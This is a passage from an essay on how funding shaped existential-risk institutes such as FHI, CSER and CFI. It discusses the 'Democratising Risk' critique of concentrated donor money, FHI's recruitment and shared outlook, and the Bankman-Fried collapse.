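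I suspect that the change of funders contributed indirectly to the friction between FHI and its host faculty. While FHI depended on academic money, it had to produce papers that the faculty understood and valued. The large gifts freed it from that requirement and let it outgrow the faculty. It came to have far more non-philosophers than philosophers, and so less and less in common with its host. The early demands that annoyed FHI's researchers may also have helped prevent conflict. The evidence for this is thin, since growth on any funder's money would have strained a small faculty's administration.

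### The criticism of concentrated funding

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies. They argued that the field relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines hopes for a vast technological future with a particular moral theory about its value. In an accompanying post, they called for more diverse funding and described disagreements with colleagues over whether donors might hold the criticism against them and their institutes.

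One reply is that the field had few donors because few people cared about the subject, and that supporting like-minded researchers does not suppress others. Another is that Cremer and Kemp did publish their criticism, from two institutes that took money from such donors, which counts against the idea that concentrated funding made dissent impossible. But their publishing is weak evidence about how many people kept quiet for fear of the consequences, since criticism that was never published can't be counted.

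FHI's history partly supports the criticism. In a personal reflection after the closure, Sandberg wrote that if the institute had an intellectual failing, it was probably a shared picture of the world and the future that needed more constant challenge. He hoped for more organisations like FHI that did not think alike, and named CSER as one. But FHI's outlook predated its dependence on Open Philanthropy. Bostrom had set out his views on existential risk by 2002, and he chose whom to hire. FHI kept only about 30% of its recruits, which can easily leave an institute with people who agree, regardless of who funds it.

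Concentrated funding also exposed FHI to a more practical danger. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried planned to give large sums to causes like FHI's, and many people from FHI's Oxford building, including its own staff, travelled to the Bahamas to see him. His business collapsed amid fraud that autumn, which removed a promising donor and damaged the reputations of those associated with him.

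CFI does not fit the critics' argument well, because it had the variety they wanted even though almost all its initial money came from a single source. Its work included feminist and non-Western approaches to AI alongside technical research. The Leverhulme Trust had no view about AI and committed its money for ten years, so CFI's researchers had little reason to guess what it wanted to hear. A single funder seems to do less harm to a centre's independence when it has no stake in the answers and the centre does not have to apply for more money soon.
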